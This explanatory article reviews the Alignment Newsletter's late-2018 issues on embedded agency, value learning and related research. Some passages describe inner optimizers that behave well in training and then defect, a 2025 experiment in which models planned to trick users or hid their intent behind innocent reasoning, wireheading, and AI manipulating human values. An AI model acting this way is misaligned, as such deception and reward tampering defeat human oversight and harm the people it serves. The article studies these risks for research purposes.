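# The Alignment Newsletter in late 2018: embedded agency, value learning and reward modeling

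## What the newsletter was and what the December 2018 issues contain

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly email digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want them to do. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in April 2018. He had been writing weekly summaries for colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and made them public because they had proved useful. Issues #36 to #39 were the last of 2018. Three research programmes took up much of the newsletter's space in late 2018: Embedded Agency, a series of posts by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); Value Learning, a series that Shah was writing and editing; and an agenda from the AI company DeepMind for training agents on learned models of human judgment.

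The first issue went to Shah and one test recipient. A year later the newsletter had 889 subscribers, up from 689 at the time of #31, according to *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019). Just over half of them opened a typical issue. Shah guessed that even if most technical safety and policy researchers had signed up, they would account for only 100 to 200 subscribers. He looked up 25 subscribers at random to find out who the others were, but learned little. Six were researchers with no public sign of interest in existential risk, and he couldn't easily find another five. He received a comment on the content perhaps once every three or four weeks, so the subscriber count is weak evidence of how much the newsletter changed anyone's thinking.

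Shah put about 15 hours into each issue. Two guest summarizers, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, added two to five hours between them and signed their own items. By September 2019, the newsletter had grown to eight active summarizers, who could be paid if they wished, and had a separate publisher, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). The EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page gives a readership of over 2,600 in May 2022, by which time Shah worked at DeepMind. Shah's running index, *Alignment Newsletter* (begun in 2018), ends at #173, dated 21 July 2022 in Robert Miles's audio edition, the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*.

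The format hardly changed. A few highlights came first, then the rest of the week's papers and posts by category, some with only a link. A full item had a summary of what the authors would agree they said and the summarizer's opinion of it. Shah considered the opinions the key feature. He argued that people write papers about ideas they already believe in, so an opinion from a researcher who didn't do the work helps others judge how much the result matters. He also admitted that he often skipped good work on the theory of agents because he found it hard to understand, and that the posts he wrote himself got no outside opinion. Both gaps matter for late 2018, when MIRI's theory and his own series were two of the main things he had to cover.

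### Four terms

Shah wrote for technical safety researchers and assumed their jargon, four pieces of which come up constantly.

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. A chess program's policy, for example, determines which move it makes in a given position. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to what an agent does or brings about, such as one point for a win. Training an agent to maximize this number is called reinforcement learning (RL). In his account of the DeepMind agenda in Alignment Newsletter #34, Shah describes reward as what to do and policy as how to do it.

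A *utility function* assigns numbers that rank outcomes or whole histories. An ideal agent maximizes its expected utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Programmers give a reward function to a training process, whereas a utility function describes what an agent or a person wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward or utility function from observed behavior. For example, you can infer that someone likes to win by watching them play enough chess, but it is harder to infer what a parent wants when they lose on purpose to a six-year-old.

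### The record, issue by issue

The December 2018 issues contain little about the three programmes, because Shah had summarized the main texts in November. Embedded Agency, about agents that are part of the world they reason about, ran in #31 (which he still cited for it in a much later issue) and finished in #32. Issue #32 also included the Value Learning posts on misspecification, which occurs when no setting of a model's parameters matches the process that produced the data. DeepMind's reward modeling agenda was the highlight of #34. Shah then began the next part of Value Learning, on goal-directed behavior, with two posts that are dated 1 and 3 December on GreaterWrong's page for *Alignment Newsletter #36* (2018). Issue #36 summarizes neither post, and #37 to #39 have no installment of the series. Shah told readers in an early 2019 issue that the sequences had started again, so the four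 December issues fell during a pause and covered other work the field was reading.

Shah posted #36 on 12 December, according to the archive at GreaterWrong (2018), a mirror of the forum LessWrong. He had just been at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, where CHAI (2018) lists him as presenting work on inferring preferences from the initial state of an environment. The issue, titled *Developing a theory of values to solve extrapolation issues* on the Alignment Forum, highlights a post by Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong argued that people's behavior, speech and facial expressions give roughly the same picture of their values today but may conflict once AI has changed the world, and that only a theory of values could then settle which to trust. Shah agreed that this was a problem but doubted that a theory would solve it, since the theory might also fit only present conditions.

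The longest item in #36 on a way to train AI covers Factored Cognition, a project of the research organization Ought. Most AI researchers reward good behavior and hope that a good decision procedure develops as a result. Ought wanted to supply the procedure itself by having people break hard questions into easier ones. Imitating such reasoning would give only human performance, which iterated amplification is meant to exceed. First, an agent A is trained to mimic a person reasoning for a short time. The person then tackles harder questions by splitting them up and passing the parts to A, a new agent learns to mimic that combination, and the process repeats. After enough rounds, the agent imitates an exponentially large tree of subquestions in polynomial time. Shah gave this as a key reason for his optimism. At the time it was a hypothesis about people as much as about machines, and Ought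 planned to test it with people alone.

Two other papers in #36 tried to explain adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. Carl-Johann Simon-Gabriel and colleagues traced the weakness to the number of input dimensions, *d*. The usual way of initializing a network gives each weight a size of about 1/√*d*. In a single-layer network the gradient simply is the weights, and an attacker who may nudge every input slightly gains in proportion to the sum of their sizes, *d* × 1/√*d* = √*d*. More pixels, more vulnerability. Shah pointed out that weights of size 1/*d* would make the effect vanish on paper, but the signal passing through the network would then shrink with *d* and learning would be hard. Marc Khoury and colleagues showed that robustness also depends on how one measures a small change. For data on concentric spheres, the best boundary against attacks that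 alter every coordinate a little guarantees √*d* times less protection, measured by ordinary distance, than the best boundary for that measure. With 10,000 coordinates that is a factor of a hundred. (Of one part of Khoury's paper Shah wrote, "I'm not sure I understand the point of the next section", and then had a go at it anyway.)

Issue #37 followed on 17 December, according to GreaterWrong. Its highlights were two posts by Wei Dai on how human values can go wrong even when AI systems serve them, and a paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on why groups enforce "silly rules" such as dress codes. Ngo, a guest contributor, summarized a paper by Scott Fujimoto and colleagues on RL from a fixed batch of data. Standard algorithms do badly there because they assign far too high values to actions that never occur in the data, and they can't try those actions to correct the estimates. Fujimoto's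 team trained a second model to propose actions like the ones in the data, and let the agent choose only among the top few. Ngo liked the paper but wanted to know more about where the data came from. The method did worse than plain imitation on data from an expert and would presumably do badly on data from someone trying to fail, while most human data lies somewhere in between.

The Christmas issue, #38, opened with a podcast interview of Shah about IRL and the state of the field. It also included the papers on shared models and computing power discussed below. *Alignment Newsletter* #39 carried a new year's greeting and came out before 8 January, the date that GreaterWrong (2019) gives for #40. Its highlight was an attack by Yang Song and colleagues that was not limited to tiny changes to existing images. They trained a generative network to produce realistic images, then searched for images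 that human raters put in one class and the target classifier put in another. The attack broke every existing defense, though Shah noted that those defenses were only claimed to protect against imperceptible changes to known images.

Caspar Oesterheld's paper in #39 deals with two programs that play a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's source code. Each could simulate the other and cooperate if the other cooperates, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. Oesterheld gave each program a small probability ε of cooperating without running a simulation. The chain of simulations then ends in cooperation, after 1/ε levels on average.

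Shah also covered a post by Tobias Baumann, who expected people to solve alignment in the narrow sense of getting an AI system to do what its operators intend. Baumann argued that advanced AI might consist of many specialized services, with no single agent to align, that people would put serious resources into the problem once it became obvious, and that some decent approaches already existed. Shah generally agreed and found the argument about resources the most compelling, provided that clear examples of the danger appear before it is too late. A reader commented on the issue that Shah's agreement had partly prompted a set of counterarguments to Baumann, and asked him to post his opinions under the original articles as well, where people could respond sooner. In his retrospective, Shah raised a related worry that a belief might spread through the field simply because everyone had read it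 in the same place, though he thought this unlikely for any single idea, given how much each issue contained.

### Splitting a model between two owners

An item in Alignment Newsletter #38 shows why it was useful to separate summary from opinion. Suppose two organizations want to train a model together, but neither wants the other to be able to run it alone. Cryptography can enforce this, but it slows the computation by several orders of magnitude. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Miljan Martic, Jan Leike and colleagues studied a much simpler method, in which each organization keeps half of the parameters (the numbers set during training) and hides them from the other.

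The scheme's security depends on how hard it is to replace the missing half of the parameters. Martic's team assumed the worst case, in which a cheat has all the training data, the training settings and half of the finished parameters, and asked how much training the cheat would need to build a model as good as the original. The cheat needs at most *C*, the amount used to train the original, because training from scratch is always possible. Starting from the known half might take less. The team found that getting 80% of the way to the original's performance was fairly easy, while matching it typically took 40 to 100% of the original training time.

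Shah noted that a partner has to join the project before cheating. With two equal partners, each owes 0.5*C*. A partner who pays that share to avoid suspicion and then retrains the whole model alone spends 0.5*C* + *C* = 1.5*C*, three times the share. The scheme is safe only if neither partner is willing to spend that much, and Shah found this assumption questionable. A cheating partner who makes good use of the known half of the model can spend as little as 0.5*C* + 0.4*C* = 0.9*C*, less than twice the share.

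He thought the assumption more reasonable with many partners. With *N* of them, each owes *C*/*N*, and a cheat who retrains from scratch spends

*C*/*N* + *C* = (*N* + 1) × *C*/*N*.

That is *N* + 1 times the cheat's share. In the newsletter Shah wrote it as (*N* + 1)*C*, which is too large by a factor of *N*. For two partners it would give 3*C*, but his own figure was 1.5*C*. The error affects the conclusion because the cheat's total spending falls as partners are added. With ten partners the cheat spends 1.1*C*, which is eleven times its share of 0.1*C* but less than the 1.5*C* it would spend with two. Adding partners therefore protects the model against members who can't afford much more than their share, but not against a rich company that has joined nine poor ones. Shah also suggested that each partner keep its own training data secret, so that even the rich company couldn't simply retrain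 the model, but he didn't know how to train a model that way.

### What fast growth in computing power implies

Earlier in 2018 OpenAI had published data on the computing power, or compute, used in the most expensive AI projects. Shah's summary in #38 gives a doubling time of three months. Many people took this as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would come sooner than they had thought. Ben Garfinkel argued that it could equally be evidence that AGI would come later. People already knew how much progress AI had made, so learning that it had taken far more compute than they had supposed should lead them to conclude that each unit of compute produces less progress. The growth in compute also can't last, because doubling every three months means growing sixteenfold in a year and about a trillionfold in ten. When that growth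 slows, progress should slow too.

Shah replied that the direction of the update depends on how one forecasts. Some people estimate how much compute AGI needs, for example from the compute a human brain uses, and ask when projects will reach it. For them, the data is a reason to expect AGI sooner. If AGI needed a million times current compute, or about twenty doublings, getting there would take forty years with a two-year doubling time but only five with a three-month one. Other people extrapolate from the rate of progress in AI without considering compute, so to a first approximation the data doesn't change their forecast, and Garfinkel's point then makes it slightly later. Shah's reply seems right, and it narrows Garfinkel's claim to people who had a good sense of progress in AI and were surprised by the compute data. Garfinkel's argument also doesn't show which way of forecasting is better,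 which is where most of the disagreement lies. The newsletter returned to brain-based estimates in #121, on "biological anchors".

The same issue had a post by a writer under the name Kythe, who doubted that compute was holding AI back. Kythe argued that researchers often skip known tricks for faster training and tune their settings by crude exhaustive search, which suggests they have compute to spare. Shah thought this mostly reflected academics' belief that progress will come from new ideas, which don't take much compute to test. The claim that compute is the bottleneck concerns large unsolved problems, where he expected researchers to be more careful. He noted that DeepMind tuned the settings of its Go program, AlphaGo, with a more efficient statistical method. ImageNet, the standard image recognition test, needed about ten thousand times less compute than AlphaGo and no longer counted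 as a large problem.

### Larks's review of the year

Near the end of #38, Shah pointed readers to a much longer survey, the *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, which a writer under the name Larks had posted on 18 December. Larks reviewed the year's papers to decide which organizations deserved donations, and judged each organization by what it had produced. Larks accepted that this put new groups at a disadvantage, since their value lies mostly in future work. Larks thought new groups should raise money from people who know them well and build a track record before asking strangers, much as a startup does before it sells shares to the public.

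Shah called the review a good roundup and noted that it included several papers he hadn't covered. A month earlier, in #34, he had reported that MIRI would from then on leave its research unpublished by default. He found that reasonable given how MIRI saw the problem, but the policy leaves a donor who judges organizations by their published work with little evidence about MIRI.

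## Embedded agency: agents that are part of the world they reason about

Most formal theories of rational action put the agent outside its environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to someone playing a video game. The player sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and never has to think about their own brain, because it isn't in the game. The standard formal version is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, meaning every program that could turn its actions into observations and rewards. It gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so that shorter programs count for more, and discards programs that conflict with what it has seen. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining programs. No computer could run AIXI, but a computer could in principle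 run any one of the environments it considers, so the agent requires more computation than anything it has to reason about.

Robots and people, by contrast, are embedded agents. An embedded agent has no fixed channels between itself and the world, is smaller than the world, can reason about and change itself, and is made of the same parts as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant drew four problems from this: how such an agent chooses, how it models the world, how it can trust a more capable successor, and how it keeps its own parts from working against it. They saw these as views of a single problem. They substantially revised the text in August 2020, so it cites some work newer than Shah's summaries.

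### Decision theory: five dollars or ten

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it knows its own source code, it may work out which bill it will take. It then has to evaluate taking the other bill, which it knows it won't do. The expected value given that action is undefined, because the formula divides by the action's probability and the result is 0/0.

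An agent that reasons by logic does worse. Suppose it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5 I get *x*, and if I take $10 I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. You would expect no such proof to exist, but let *P* be the statement "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get $0".

1. Suppose *P* is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
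2. It gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the other half is true as well. In logic, an "if" statement with a false premise is true whatever follows.
4. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true, and the agent can prove this much by following steps 1 to 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*.

The agent therefore proves *P* and takes the $5. Extra thinking time doesn't help, because it lets the agent find the proof.

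People often suggest that a real agent will always have some doubt about what it will do, if only because a cosmic ray might hit its circuits. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this doubt lets the agent calculate what would happen if it took each action, but doesn't ensure that the results are reasonable. An agent might always turn left because it believes that it would turn right only if its circuits were damaged, and that a damaged agent would fare badly. Forcing the agent to try every action occasionally gives it real data, but only about what happens when it acts unpredictably. For example, someone applying to be a security guard might get away with one random theft, because even an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character couldn't have foreseen it. But the interviewer would foresee a habit of stealing and reject the applicant.

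In *Alignment Newsletter 31*, Shah called his opinion on this "ramblings about topics I haven't thought about much". He doubted that there is one correct way to evaluate such hypotheticals. People seem to build causal models of some parts of the world, especially their own actions, but not of others, such as arithmetic, so they can imagine taking the other bill but not 2 + 2 making 3. An AI system might also learn causal models from experience, and he saw no obvious reason why this would fail as systems became more capable. He conceded that it would be hard to handle cases in which another agent resembles or predicts the one making the choice.

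Demski and Garrabrant illustrate prediction with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then gives his honest probability *p* that it is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she draws a low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, and she loses $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says ½ and she loses 25 cents every time. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, she does what she would have committed to before the draw, so she hides the low card. The difficulty is that her earlier self must foresee every situation that could arise, which is impossible for an agent smaller than its world.

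### Embedded world-models: an opponent who reads the prediction

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts weight toward the ones that predict well. The usual guarantees require the true hypothesis to be in the set. An embedded agent can't assume this, because a complete model of the world would have to contain the agent, including the model. Even without the true hypothesis, if the agent gives a hypothesis a prior weight of *w*, that hypothesis can out-predict the agent by at most log(1/*w*) in total, however many predictions they make. For a weight of one in a thousand, that is about ten bits. But the agent's beliefs may still swing back and forth forever, and good predictions on this measure don't guarantee good actions. Shah called this one of the problems that confused him most. When all its hypotheses have failed, a Bayesian agent goes with the one that has failed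 least, and he wasn't sure how to deal with that even approximately.

Other agents can also make a model false on purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose your model predicts that your opponent will play rock, so you play paper. An opponent who can work out your prediction plays scissors. Whatever definite move you predict, the opponent plays a different one. Game theory avoids the paradox by having both players choose each move with probability 1/3. But this solution treats the players as special and assumes they know what to expect from each other, which leaves out agents that have to learn about their opponents as they learn about everything else.

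Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a more general solution in 2015, called a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. A program can query a reflective oracle about whether some program outputs 1 with a probability above *p*, even if that program uses the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below, but may answer at random if the two are equal. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly ½, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

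Agents with such an oracle can model each other as ordinary parts of the world, but they still need unlimited computing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. Real reasoners don't know every consequence of theirs. For example, you can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. In 2016, Garrabrant and others made an early attempt at a theory of this kind of uncertainty, called logical induction. It requires beliefs to resist bets based on quickly computable facts, but not every possible bet.

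### Robust delegation: Goodhart's law and trust in a successor

An agent that can't work everything out may build a more capable successor, or become one by learning. Demski and Garrabrant treat these as the same problem, because an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its world. The agent has to trust its successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do. Formal accounts of this trust tend to fail in one of two ways. If the agent trusts its future self because it trusts the output of its own reasoning, it is inconsistent, again because of Löb's theorem. If it has no reason for that trust, it can put off a task forever, confident each day that it will do the task later.

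The agent also has to specify what the successor should aim for. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure. Demski and Garrabrant describe four ways this happens. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will be disappointed on average, because height is only a noisy sign of ability. A measure may work over the ordinary range and fail at extremes that only a strong optimizer reaches. A measure may also correlate with the goal without causing it, just as people carry umbrellas when it rains but carrying one doesn't bring rain. Finally, other agents may manipulate a measure that someone relies on. Roughly speaking, noise causes trouble even under weak optimization and manipulation only under strong optimization, so a measure that has worked so far may fail with a more capable system.

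One response is to optimize less. Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which starts from a range of actions that people trust on average and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *f*. If the average error over the trusted range is at most *c*, the expected overestimate is at most *c*/*f*, because in the worst case all the error is in the top fraction. Picking from the top 1% can therefore multiply the error by 100, and picking from the top 0.1% by 1,000. A smaller *f* seems to improve performance until it fails, perhaps suddenly. It is also unclear where the trusted range would come from.

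A successor that pursues reward has a reason to seize control of the reward signal, a behavior researchers call wireheading. An agent that scores its plans with its current utility function doesn't have this reason, because a plan to tamper with that function scores badly. But an agent that is still learning what people want might find it easier to change what they want, for instance by giving them a drug that makes them want only the drug. Shah said robust delegation was much closer to his work than the other problems were, and he left most of his thoughts on it for the Value Learning series.

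### Subsystem alignment: delusion boxes and inner optimizers

The parts of an agent can also work against each other. For example, one part might model the world while another makes decisions to raise some quantity in the model. The decision-maker can change the world, or it can put the model in a *delusion box*, feeding it false data so that the quantity only appears to rise.

An agent often has to split a large task into smaller ones, so parts with separate aims are hard to avoid. A subsystem that builds stairs shouldn't pursue stairs at the expense of the house. Shah thought this argument assumed that every subsystem has long-term goals. A subgoal can instead come with a time limit, a restricted set of actions, or a rule to use only normal methods. When he wrote the newsletter, for example, he aimed only to write a good one, without thinking about his larger goals, yet he didn't keep rechecking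 every word until the email went out. His objection seems right for subgoals that somebody sets deliberately, and Demski and Garrabrant granted that those might not be very hard to handle. They worried more about subsystems that nobody designed.

Such subsystems can come from search. Machine learning searches a huge space of possible programs for one that scores well. On a hard enough task, the program it finds may be an inner optimizer, which Demski and Garrabrant call a "mesa-optimizer", meaning a program that pursues a goal of its own. That goal only has to fit the training objective on the training examples. They give evolution as an example. Natural selection favored reproduction and produced people, whose desires tend to go along with reproduction but also led them to invent birth control.

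An inner optimizer that understood its situation could behave well during training in order to survive it, and then stop behaving well. Demski and Garrabrant use a toy problem to show why testing might not catch this. A safe program prints only 1s, while an unsafe one eventually prints a 0. To be sure that a program of length *L* is safe just by watching it, you have to wait as long as the slowest unsafe program of that length takes to print its first 0. That wait grows with *L* faster than any computable function. The problem would be easy for anyone who could read the code, so the argument is as much a reason to understand what goes on inside trained models as a reason for pessimism.

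Shah agreed "quite strongly" with this part of the series. He thought inner optimizers were quite likely to appear, though not certain, and could be catastrophic if nobody kept them in check. He reasoned that a good solution to a complex problem would probably include an optimizer that could adjust to different circumstances. He suggested picturing OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2.

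### Curiosity, deconfusion and secrecy

Garrabrant presented embedded agency as a puzzle, and didn't claim that future AI systems would fail because they were bad at hypotheticals. He argued that curiosity was a better guide to the puzzle than a direct search for safety measures. Researchers trying to prevent a particular danger are tempted to rely on whatever shaky assumptions let them make progress, while curious researchers look for what confuses them.

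Nate Soares made a related case in MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018). He called the aim "deconfusion", which meant learning to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, students today can avoid the confusion about infinity that even the best mathematicians of 1700 had, because later mathematicians worked out concepts that others could learn. Soares thought that today's concepts of optimization were too confused for anyone to aim a powerful AI system precisely. Evolution had produced general intelligence without understanding it, so AI researchers might do the same. MIRI was therefore looking for new foundations for optimization that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to standard machine learning methods.

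Soares also defended MIRI's new policy of leaving research unpublished by default. He argued that insights into alignment might also help people build more capable AI, and that researchers who worried about this were avoiding whole areas of thought. They reported thinking more freely in closed sessions. He also doubted that outsiders would get much from half-formed ideas. He expected the policy to substantially hurt recruitment, outside feedback and funding. Buck Shlegeris invited questions from the public in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, but warned that he couldn't answer many of those about his technical work.

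Shah broadly supported deconfusion, but MIRI had given too little detail for him to judge the new research. He was also less confident than MIRI that anyone could write down a clean general theory of intelligence, since intelligence might depend heavily on its environment. He didn't hold this view strongly, and he didn't want everyone at MIRI to move to applied work. Progress toward such a theory would have been the best evidence against his view, but MIRI now planned to keep that progress mostly private.

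At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that its new research push had largely failed, and in 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

### Later work

Garrabrant continued to publish on embedded agency. His Cartesian frames (2020) describe a situation as a table, with a row for each thing the agent might do, a column for each thing the rest of the world might do, and the outcome in each cell. The same world can be described by many tables, so researchers can study the boundary between agent and environment instead of taking it for granted. His finite factored sets (2021) break a set of possible worlds into independent factors and use them to derive which facts come before others. Both are tools for describing the problem, not designs for an agent.

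Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and others set out the theory of inner optimizers at length in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights June 25* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained language models on harmful behavior with their written reasoning turned off. With the reasoning back on, the models misbehaved broadly. Some wrote out plans to trick the user, while others gave innocent-sounding reasons, so reading the reasoning wasn't a reliable check. This supports Demski and Garrabrant's doubts about testing. But the researchers trained the bad behavior in deliberately, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often ordinary training would produce an inner optimizer.

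The theory of embedded agents has recently advanced mainly through reflective oracles. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI's guarantees fail if the world contains another AIXI, because the true environment is then no longer among those AIXI considers. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied the most direct repair, an AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations. They proved that even in a trivial environment that returns each action, it doesn't reliably learn the rule for some sequences of actions. An adversary chooses those sequences in the proof, and the agent might never produce them itself. They preferred a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, which avoids the problem and which an ordinary program can approximate ever more closely. However, they considered its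 unlimited computing power a serious limitation and didn't know how it would handle improving itself.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct players that all give some probability to each other's actual strategies, and an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies worlds that an agent can only partly model. Suppose every second digit of a sequence repeats the one before it, and the other digits follow no computable rule. The standard predictor behind AIXI can fail to learn even this simple pattern, but Kusum proved that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns it. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that applies the rule to the repeated digits and copies the predictor's forecasts for the rest. The hypothesis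 can outperform the predictor by at most the hypothesis's description length plus a constant, so the predictor can't keep mispredicting the repeated digits forever.

Kusum's predictor can therefore work with an incomplete model of the world, but it needs an oracle that no real agent has. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) starts with an environment that runs the agent as one of its computations. It measures the agent's capabilities by the length of the shortest program that reproduces the agent's behavior.

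## Value learning: inferring what people want, and whether AI must have goals

An embedded agent needs a goal, and the obvious source is the people it works for. Shah's Value Learning sequence distinguishes two versions of this idea. In *ambitious* value learning, an AI system learns what a person or all of humanity wants well enough that it could optimize the result without limit. In *narrow* value learning, it learns what someone wants in a particular task or setting, such as how they like their email sorted. Shah later recalled that when he joined the field in late 2017, he thought alignment meant constructing a utility function for an AI system to optimize. The sequence came largely out of his move away from that view, and its first part mostly explains why ambitious value learning is so hard.

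### One behavior, opposite goals

The parent who loses at chess to a six-year-old may have wanted to lose and chosen good moves for losing. They may also have wanted to win and chosen terrible moves, or not cared and moved out of habit. All three explanations fit the same game. To choose between them, you need to know how good the parent is at getting what they want, which you can't learn from the moves alone.

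Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a mathematical result. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a pair for which *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer can't help. At least three odd pairs always fit:

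- a planner that produces π whatever the reward is, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

The person's real planner *p* also has an opposite, −*p*, which treats every reward function as its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, so someone who pursues *R* with ordinary human failings behaves exactly like someone who wants −*R* but plans as if they wanted *R*, with the same failings.

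When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. In the simplest pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function gives π. A little more code turns π into any of the three odd pairs, so each of them is nearly as simple as the simplest pair. Flipping two signs also takes little code, so (−*p*, −*R*) is about as simple as (*p*, *R*).

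The result has two gaps. First, program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair is the single character 0. Second, Armstrong and Mindermann argued but didn't prove that the true pair is more complex than the odd ones. It would have to include, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. Even without this argument, the sign flip is a problem, because an AI system that can't tell *R* from −*R* might do the worst thing possible by the person's own standards.

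### Wrong models and shared assumptions

Researchers who use IRL get around this by assuming a planner. A common choice is noisy rationality, which gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that people usually do what is best for them and make random mistakes. But real mistakes are often systematic, and under this assumption a mistake that someone keeps making counts as evidence that they like the result.

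This is a case of misspecification, in which the model can't match the person however much data it gets. The parameters that should describe what the person wants end up accounting for whatever the rest of the model can't. Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt gave examples in a post for the sequence. A model that leaves out reflexes might infer that you dislike someone you hit by accident. If you walk to a cafe that turns out to be closed, a model that assumes you knew it was closed might infer that you enjoy walks. And if a student studies all the time to get a good grade, a model that ignores long-term plans might infer that the student likes studying. That last model could predict the student's behavior correctly 99% of the time, but it would fail once an AI system acted on it, perhaps by bringing the student more textbooks after the final exam.

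Armstrong replied to his own impossibility result in a post that Shah covered in Alignment Newsletter #37. He argued that people infer each other's preferences quite well. For example, they mostly agree on whether someone is angry and what the anger implies about what that person wants. The theorem shows that this is impossible without assumptions, so people must share strong assumptions about each other, which researchers could try to identify. Shah thought this was a reason for optimism, but noted that even someone who understood the algorithm behind a person's behavior would still need assumptions about which parts of it were values and which were mistakes.

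Jan Kulveit doubted that people have a single utility function. In a post covered in the same issue, he preferred to model the mind as several interacting agents, and suggested that researchers infer one utility function from such a group, optimize it, and see whether one agent's goals take over. Shah agreed that people don't optimize a fixed utility function, but he would have made the model less precise instead, for example by using one giant neural network, to lower the chance of misspecification. A more flexible model, however, allows more explanations of the same behavior. Shah accepted that researchers would probably have to give up on a neat formal definition of "values", but thought this was probably fine because iterated amplification doesn't need one.

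### Why groups enforce silly rules

An observer can also misjudge how much people care about something. An AI system that sees people punish breaches of dress codes might conclude that they care about ties as much as about property. The paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in #37 offers another explanation for the punishment. If bystanders enforce a rule that protects nobody, everyone can be more confident that they would also report a thief.

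In the model, each important game has a potential rule-breaker, a victim and a bystander. If the bystander would punish a violation, the rule-breaker behaves and the victim gains 1. Otherwise the rule-breaker offends and the victim loses 1. When a share *p* of bystanders punish, the victim can expect

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1,

which is positive only if more than half of them punish. Members need to estimate *p* to decide whether to stay in the group. Silly games work the same way except that the victim always gets 0, so members can learn who punishes without anybody getting hurt.

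The density of silly rules is the share of all games that are silly. With a density of *d*, members have 1/(1 − *d*) games to learn from for each important one, so a density of 0.8 gives them five instead of one. But a bystander loses some payoff, *c*, each time they signal a willingness to punish, even in silly games. Hadfield-Menell's team proved that if *c* were zero, the group would keep adding silly rules until almost all games were silly.

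In simulations with a low *c*, groups with many silly rules coped better when their members became less confident in enforcement, because the members quickly relearned the true *p*. Groups with few silly rules could fall apart even though membership was still worthwhile. If *p* really had dropped below one half, groups with many silly rules broke up much sooner, as they should. When members were already fairly sure of *p*, they learned little from silly rules, and the cost of the rules made collapse more likely. Shah really liked the paper, though he saw the model as a precise way to explain an effect, not a close description of reality. For value learning, the result means that how often people enforce a rule is a poor measure of how much they care about what it requires.

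### Wei Dai: values that go wrong

In his two posts in #37, Wei Dai pointed out that a person who suddenly gained great power, or could think much faster, might do things that others would consider bad. Dai wanted AI systems to be more cautious than people and less prone to their biases. If that was too hard, they could learn from *idealized humans*, imaginary people living in a safe, familiar environment with all their basic needs met. What real people want would still be good evidence of what idealized people want, but where the two differed, the AI system would treat the real people's values as corrupted and ignore them.

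AI could itself corrupt human values, perhaps by accident, through more addictive games or persuasive but wrong moral arguments. Or it might give everyone a pleasant drug without side effects, after which probably nobody would check whether this was what they had wanted. Rival groups could also use their AI systems to change other people's values on purpose. The attacker has a clear goal, getting people to act on the attacker's values, while the defender has to tell manipulation from useful information.

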